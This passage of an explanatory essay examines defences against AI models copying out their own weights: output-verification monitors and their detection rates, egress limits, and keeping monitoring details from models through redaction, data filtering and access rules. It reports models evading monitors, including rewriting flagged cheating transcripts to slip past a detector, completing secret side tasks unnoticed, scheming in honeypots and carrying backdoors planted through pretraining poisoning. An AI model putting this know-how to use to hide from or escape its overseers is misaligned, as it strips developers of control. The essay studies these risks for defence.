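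An attacker who knows the seed can predict the rerun's output and is much harder to catch. The table shows the share of such attacks that the monitor detected within 250 answers.

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two models that escaped detection use only some of their parameters for each token, and their honest answers contained more mismatches that the monitor could not easily account for. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to conclude that this design was the cause. If the pattern did hold more widely, the monitor would be less useful to developers whose largest models use this design.

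The fastest undetected leak on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried about 0.03 bits per token. If every answer in a terabyte of daily text leaked at that rate, the attacker would get about 1.9 GB a day. Leaking a 2 TB model would take nearly three years, or 66 days with sixteenfold compression. A real monitor would see far more than 250 answers and might eventually catch some of these leaks. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in only about 8,400 tokens, so the check can't be relied on to protect small secrets, including some that might give access to the weights another way.

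### What remains after the attacker reaches the server

These studies all allow for an attacker who already controls the inference server, which no model is known to have done. The results therefore don't measure how likely a model is to gain that control, but they do show what would still be difficult for a model that had it.

In the replication experiments, nobody limited how fast the agents could send data. A guarded server adds a step between reaching the weights and running a copy of them:

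P(working copy) = P(reaches readable weights) × P(gets them out unnoticed) × P(gets the copy running).

Take the earlier illustration of a 1% chance of reaching the weights, and the 83% success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 once it had found the files. With compression, a leak of 12.5 days and a 5% chance of detection each day, the total is

0.01 × 0.53 × 0.83 ≈ 0.4%.

In this example, the chance of copying out the weights is practically zero without compression. Even if a model knew exactly where its weights were, its success would still depend on how well they compress and how closely its developer watches the traffic.

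For the output checks to work, the developer must keep the trusted server and the logs out of the attacker's reach and ensure that every outgoing message answers a real request. The developer must also calibrate the monitor on honest traffic before the attack starts, or it will treat the leak as normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* mentions a further gap that matters more for self-exfiltration than for human theft. The check detects outputs that differ from what the model itself would produce. If the model's own answers gave away its weights, the rerun would produce the same answers and the check would find nothing wrong. To leak its weights this way, the model would first need some way to read them.

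None of these defences stops a rogue internal deployment. Redwood Research raised the same concern about human attackers, who could break into a data centre and run the model there unmonitored. Redwood considered this much less bad than losing the weights, and expected that a developer could make it hard for attackers to continue for long without being detected.

Knowing about the defences would still help an attacker, even though knowing where the weights are no longer does. On two of the four models, the seed made the difference between certain detection and none, and an attacker who could predict which answers the developer would check could leave those alone. Developers can design their systems to keep both the seed and the choice of answers secret, for example by storing the seed on a separate machine that the inference server can't read.

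## Keeping information from the model

A seed is easy to keep secret because it is short and the developer can change it for every request. How a company stores its weights and monitors its agents is harder to hide, since employees need this information to do their jobs. A developer has four main ways to keep such details from a model. It can leave them out of prompts, redact them from public reports, filter them out of training data, and restrict what an agent inside the company can read.

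In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that its reviews of what models have already done "rely to a significant extent on security by obscurity". Security by obscurity is protection that depends on the attacker, in this case the model, not knowing how the defences work.

### What models guess about their monitoring

Anthropic knew of some weaknesses in its monitoring and asked models to guess the most important ones. Earlier models, Mythos Preview, and a version of Mythos Preview that refuses fewer requests all failed to mention them. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit the weaknesses competently unless a prompt described them, although a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of them.

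Anthropic expects a monitor's weaknesses to act much like a fixed reduction in the share of bad actions it catches, as long as the model doesn't know about them. Suppose a model could do something harmful in ten ways, and a monitor catches nine of them but always misses the tenth. A model that picks a way at random gets caught 90% of the time, but a model that knows to use the tenth way never gets caught. A second monitor that missed a random tenth of all attempts would catch both models 90% of the time. Hiding the weakness therefore makes the first monitor work as well as the second, until the model learns about it.

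Anthropic gives no figures for the guessing test. Ordinary refusals are an unlikely explanation for the results, because the test included the version that refuses less, but a model might have deliberately withheld its best guess. Mythos Preview seems to be poor at concealment. In SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with almost none for earlier models.

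A more serious limitation is that the models were only guessing, whereas an agent at work can also try something and see what happens. Another Anthropic experiment shows how much feedback can help. Anthropic took transcripts of cheating that a monitor for training runs reliably caught, and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. With one attempt each, the rewrites lowered detection rates by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still caught every kind of cheating often enough to rate it a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds of edits and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the kinds of cheating fell below that level.

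Anthropic considers the second set-up unrealistically hostile because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. The result still suggests that a developer should hide a monitor's verdicts from agents at least as carefully as it hides the monitor's design. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* similarly raises the possibility that companies should limit who knows some details of a model audit, if an attacker gains a large advantage from repeated attempts against it.

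### Leaving details out of prompts

Anthropic gives most of its agents no information about its automatic monitoring. Agents are generally bad at guessing what monitoring is in place, so Anthropic thinks an agent that wanted to set up a rogue internal deployment would plausibly fail some of the time. A developer can also withhold from a model its exact version, server addresses and account names. Withholding information is the cheapest of the four measures because it requires no retraining.

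Keeping information from the model stops working when the task itself requires the details. An agent that repairs a monitor has to read the monitor's code. Anthropic acknowledges that descriptions of its weaknesses may appear in prompts. It discusses when this might happen, but only in the part of the report that it withheld from the public. Tasks that require such details deserve extra care, since Google DeepMind's honeypot tests produced the most scheming when Gemini models were working on a monitor for scheming.

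Not telling an agent about the monitoring could make it less likely to be deterred. For current models the loss is probably small, since information about human review had inconsistent effects in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated offices.

### Redacting public reports

Later models may train on a company's public reports, and agents can find them by searching the web. Anthropic removes text from its risk reports if it would make misuse easier, or if it would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. It redacts weaknesses in its monitoring for a further reason, "to avoid leaking these in future search and training data". Redaction mainly limits what a model can learn about monitoring, though Anthropic also cut passages from its section on weight security.

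The remaining text still confirms that weaknesses exist, which might prompt a model to look for them. Redaction also offers little protection inside the company. Anthropic made the full text available to its technical employees and to the team that stress-tests its reports. An agent searching company documents under one of these employees' accounts could find it, unless the company blocks agents from opening the file. Redaction is therefore most useful against future models and agents outside the company, but agents inside the company are in the best position to use the redacted information.

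### Filtering training data

A company can leave other people's publications out of its training data, even though it can't redact them. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposed removing texts about how models work internally and about methods for detecting and neutralising misaligned systems. A crude version would leave out the main alignment forums and machine-learning preprints. The post suggested that the safety gains might be large and the loss of general ability almost zero.

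*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) makes the narrower proposal that developers filter out facts about specific training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms when they train potentially dangerous models. This is meant to make it less useful for a model to metagame, which means to reason about how the developer trains and scores it instead of about the task. Cam cites reports that some models already do this: GLM-5.3 spontaneously considered how its actions could change its later behaviour through training, and Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how one training method reinforces behaviour. Cam is confident that filtering would help somewhat, but acknowledges that the reasons rely heavily on intuition and conceptual argument.

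Incident reports are an obvious candidate for filtering. O'Brien works with Cam at Geodesic Research, a British organisation that studies how pretraining affects alignment. He points out that without filtering, future models will train on detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, though he thinks it is unclear how much these would help a misaligned model. The accounts describe the systems of July 2026, which OpenAI has since changed, but their general lessons about what works will stay useful for longer.

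Anthropic already uses a limited form of filtering to keep public sets of alignment tests out of its training data. It searches for canary strings, which are distinctive markers that a test's creators insert so that developers can recognise the test. A canary string doesn't help when somebody describes the test in their own words.

Filtering mostly affects three of the seven kinds of fact: how the sandbox relates to the other machines, what the developer monitors, and whether the situation is a test. Public text rarely includes where a company's weights are or who can open them, so there is little to filter out. Instructions for running a model on a new machine are public, but filtering out everything about serving software would make a coding agent much less useful.

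### What filtering costs

O'Brien and three colleagues from Geodesic Research and Redwood Research have tested filtering out the most relevant material. They trained models from scratch with and without "subversion-relevant" information, such as strategies for subverting oversight and descriptions of the defences. The filtered models knew significantly less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. This is encouraging because the two subjects share a vocabulary, so filtering could easily have reduced knowledge of both.

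Experiments on other subjects have had similar results. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that filtering information about weapons out of a model's training data reduced its advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, without otherwise harming its abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters trained without text related to biological threats, also with no observed loss of other abilities. The filter kept documents that contained no blocklisted terms and sent the rest to a small classifier, which used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

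A company could easily put the names of its internal tools on a blocklist. *Position* (2026), which argues that censors could also use alignment methods, notes that simple rules such as keyword matching are good at removing specific facts, while abstract ideas require a trained classifier. A general understanding of how insiders avoid detection is abstract, and it also appears in crime novels, court records and textbooks on fraud.

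*DETER* (2026) explains that the documents left after filtering still teach some of the unwanted subject along with wanted skills, so removing more documents takes away more of both. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this problem by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and found that their method reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. It also worked better on larger models. In medicine, their largest filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

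Mistakes in choosing training data are slow to correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments with data selection can be expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results. A company that learns after training that a document was sensitive can't remove that information from the model without retraining it.

Developers also want models to help with security and safety research, and a model that knows little about monitoring is poorly suited to building monitors. Developers could address this by filtering the training data and then putting the removed documents in the prompts of the few agents that need them.

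### How models get the facts back

That solution is possible because filtered models can still use the missing facts when these are in the prompt or come from a search, as *Deep Ignorance* found with its own models. Filtering therefore provides little protection against an agent with web access, except that the agent has to look for the facts, and a search for how its developer monitors it leaves a record.

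A model may also work out what the filter removed. The AI researcher Owain Evans explains in an interview with Qureshi that models can combine individually harmless clues with what they learnt in pretraining and infer something much broader. Evans was talking about how models pick up a character or a worldview, but facts about security could combine in the same way. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that any AI smart enough to be dangerous can figure out for itself that resources are useful and that it can't achieve its goals if somebody shuts it down.

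A capable model can work out general principles without being told them. For example, it can infer that its developer probably reads samples of its transcripts and limits outgoing data, because most sensible developers would. But it has to find a source for details like the name of a storage system or which of two possible checks the company built, because several answers fit everything it knows.

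A model can also regain filtered information through later training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models got worse at viral proteins and mostly kept their other abilities. But about $80 worth of further training on the missing sequences restored the lost ability, even in the largest models. This matters most for open-weight models, which anybody can train further. A closed model can't normally retrain itself, but its developer trains it further all the time, often on tasks that run on the developer's own machines. A filter on pretraining data would not remove what the model learnt from those tasks, including habits like those OpenAI's research model may have picked up.

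Filtering training data seems to affect a model's knowledge more than its motives. O'Brien describes an earlier experiment in which he and his colleagues removed almost all discussion of AI from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. This improved the model's alignment only modestly, and adding positive stories about AI helped far more.

### Restricting what internal agents can read

The most specific facts are in a company's own code, chat and documents, which aren't covered by redacting public documents or filtering web text. Under a need-to-know rule, an agent can open only what its task requires. For example, an agent that redesigns a customer page would not see how the company serves its models. The rule can keep an agent from learning where the weights are, how the machines connect, who has access and what the company monitors. Controls on the weights themselves are a separate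 measure that limits what an agent can do with such facts.

The rule protects least in the riskiest case, an agent that maintains the serving code, because that agent has to read the code. A company could divide the work so that no agent sees both the network layout and the monitoring, but agents may pass on what they learn, as OpenAI's did in July.

Facts also tend to be in many places at once. The location of a set of weights might be in a configuration file, an old incident report and a dozen chat threads. Suppose that 20 documents contain it and that the company correctly restricts each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that at least one stays readable is

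1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

For this reason it is easier to give an agent access to a short list of documents than to give it everything and try to remove the sensitive parts. But this need-to-know rule would slow daily work, because agents would have less access than the employees they work for and would more often have to stop and ask for a file.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case against secrecy

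In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has everything about the system except the key. A key is short, few people need it, and its users can replace it after a leak. Everyone who builds or maintains a system knows its design, and replacing a design can take years. Security engineers have since applied the principle to much more than ciphers.

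Only some defences against self-exfiltration meet Kerckhoffs's standard. An egress limit does, because it works even against an attacker who knows the exact figure. The seed and the choice of which answers to check are proper keys, because a developer can keep changing them at random. A monitor with a fixed weakness fails the standard if it is safe only while that weakness stays secret.

Leaks are more damaging when the attacker is a model. If a former employee tells a criminal group how a company monitors its agents, only that group learns it, but if the employee publishes the same details in a blog post, every copy of every model later trained on that post may know them. The company can remove the post only from its own training data. *If Anyone Builds It* argues more broadly that a plan for aligning AI is not serious if it depends on nobody on the internet saying the wrong thing.

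Anthropic notes that somebody could poison a model by tampering with its training data. The data could then contain detailed instructions on what to do and how copies should coordinate, which would make the model better at getting past the defences. Anthropic therefore expects its monitoring to be somewhat less effective against a model poisoned by a skilled person or by an earlier Claude model with the relevant information. However, it thinks either would be very unlikely to try to include the most useful information.

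Tampering may not take much data. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into coding agents using clean data. When a trigger appeared, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. Without the trigger, the agents behaved normally. The attack still worked some of the time when only one part in 200,000 of the text was poisoned. The result shows that hidden content can survive later clean training. However, Zhang planted a behaviour, not knowledge of a company's defences, and the result doesn't show that anyone has planted such knowledge in a model.

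Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Anthropic shows the full text of its report to some outside reviewers and asks whether the redactions are appropriate. But a few reviewers will miss things that a wider readership might catch, and other companies can't check whether they have the same weakness. Readers also can't always tell why a passage is missing. A footnote to the paragraph on monitoring weaknesses gives intellectual property as the reason for a cut, while the paragraph refers to keeping details out of training data. In its general report from February, Anthropic withheld an entire appendix, including the title.

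Better filtering could reduce this conflict. If every developer reliably kept documents with an agreed marker out of its training data, companies could publish more for human readers without teaching it to models. That would require cooperation from competitors, including those abroad, and agents could still find the documents by searching. *Position* also warns that the tools for removing dangerous facts from training data would work equally well on historical events that a government wanted people to forget.

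### When secrecy still helps

Defenders of secrecy can reply that it doesn't have to be perfect, because it is one layer among several and a model that lacks a fact has to look for it, which gives the developer a chance to notice. The value of secrecy then depends on the monitoring. In the earlier example, the model needs six facts and makes five wrong guesses for each one it lacks. Suppose that secrecy lowers its chance of knowing each fact from 0.95 to 0.8. If each wrong guess carries a 10% chance of detection, the model's chance of getting all six facts unnoticed falls from 88% to 60%. If each wrong guess carries only a 1% chance, secrecy achieves very little, lowering the model's chance from 99% to 94%.

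Somebody also has to act on the alarm, and OpenAI took three weeks to do so. The reply also depends on the agent needing to explore. An agent in a customer's sandbox does, but one that reads infrastructure code as part of its job has less need to. The reply is weaker still if agents can share notes.

Calling secrecy one layer also assumes that the other layers would hold without it. An egress limit or a rule that two people must approve access would hold, but Anthropic's monitoring in April may not have, because the METR tester's best strategy reliably evaded it. The monitoring depended on attackers not knowing what the tester knew. In early 2026, models' lack of skill also protected Anthropic. As models become more skilled, Anthropic will need either to fix the weaknesses in its monitoring or to rely on no model learning about them. A developer can find out which of its defences depend on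 secrecy by testing them against red teams that have a full description of the system, as Shah and colleagues recommend for tests against human misuse. It can still keep that description private.
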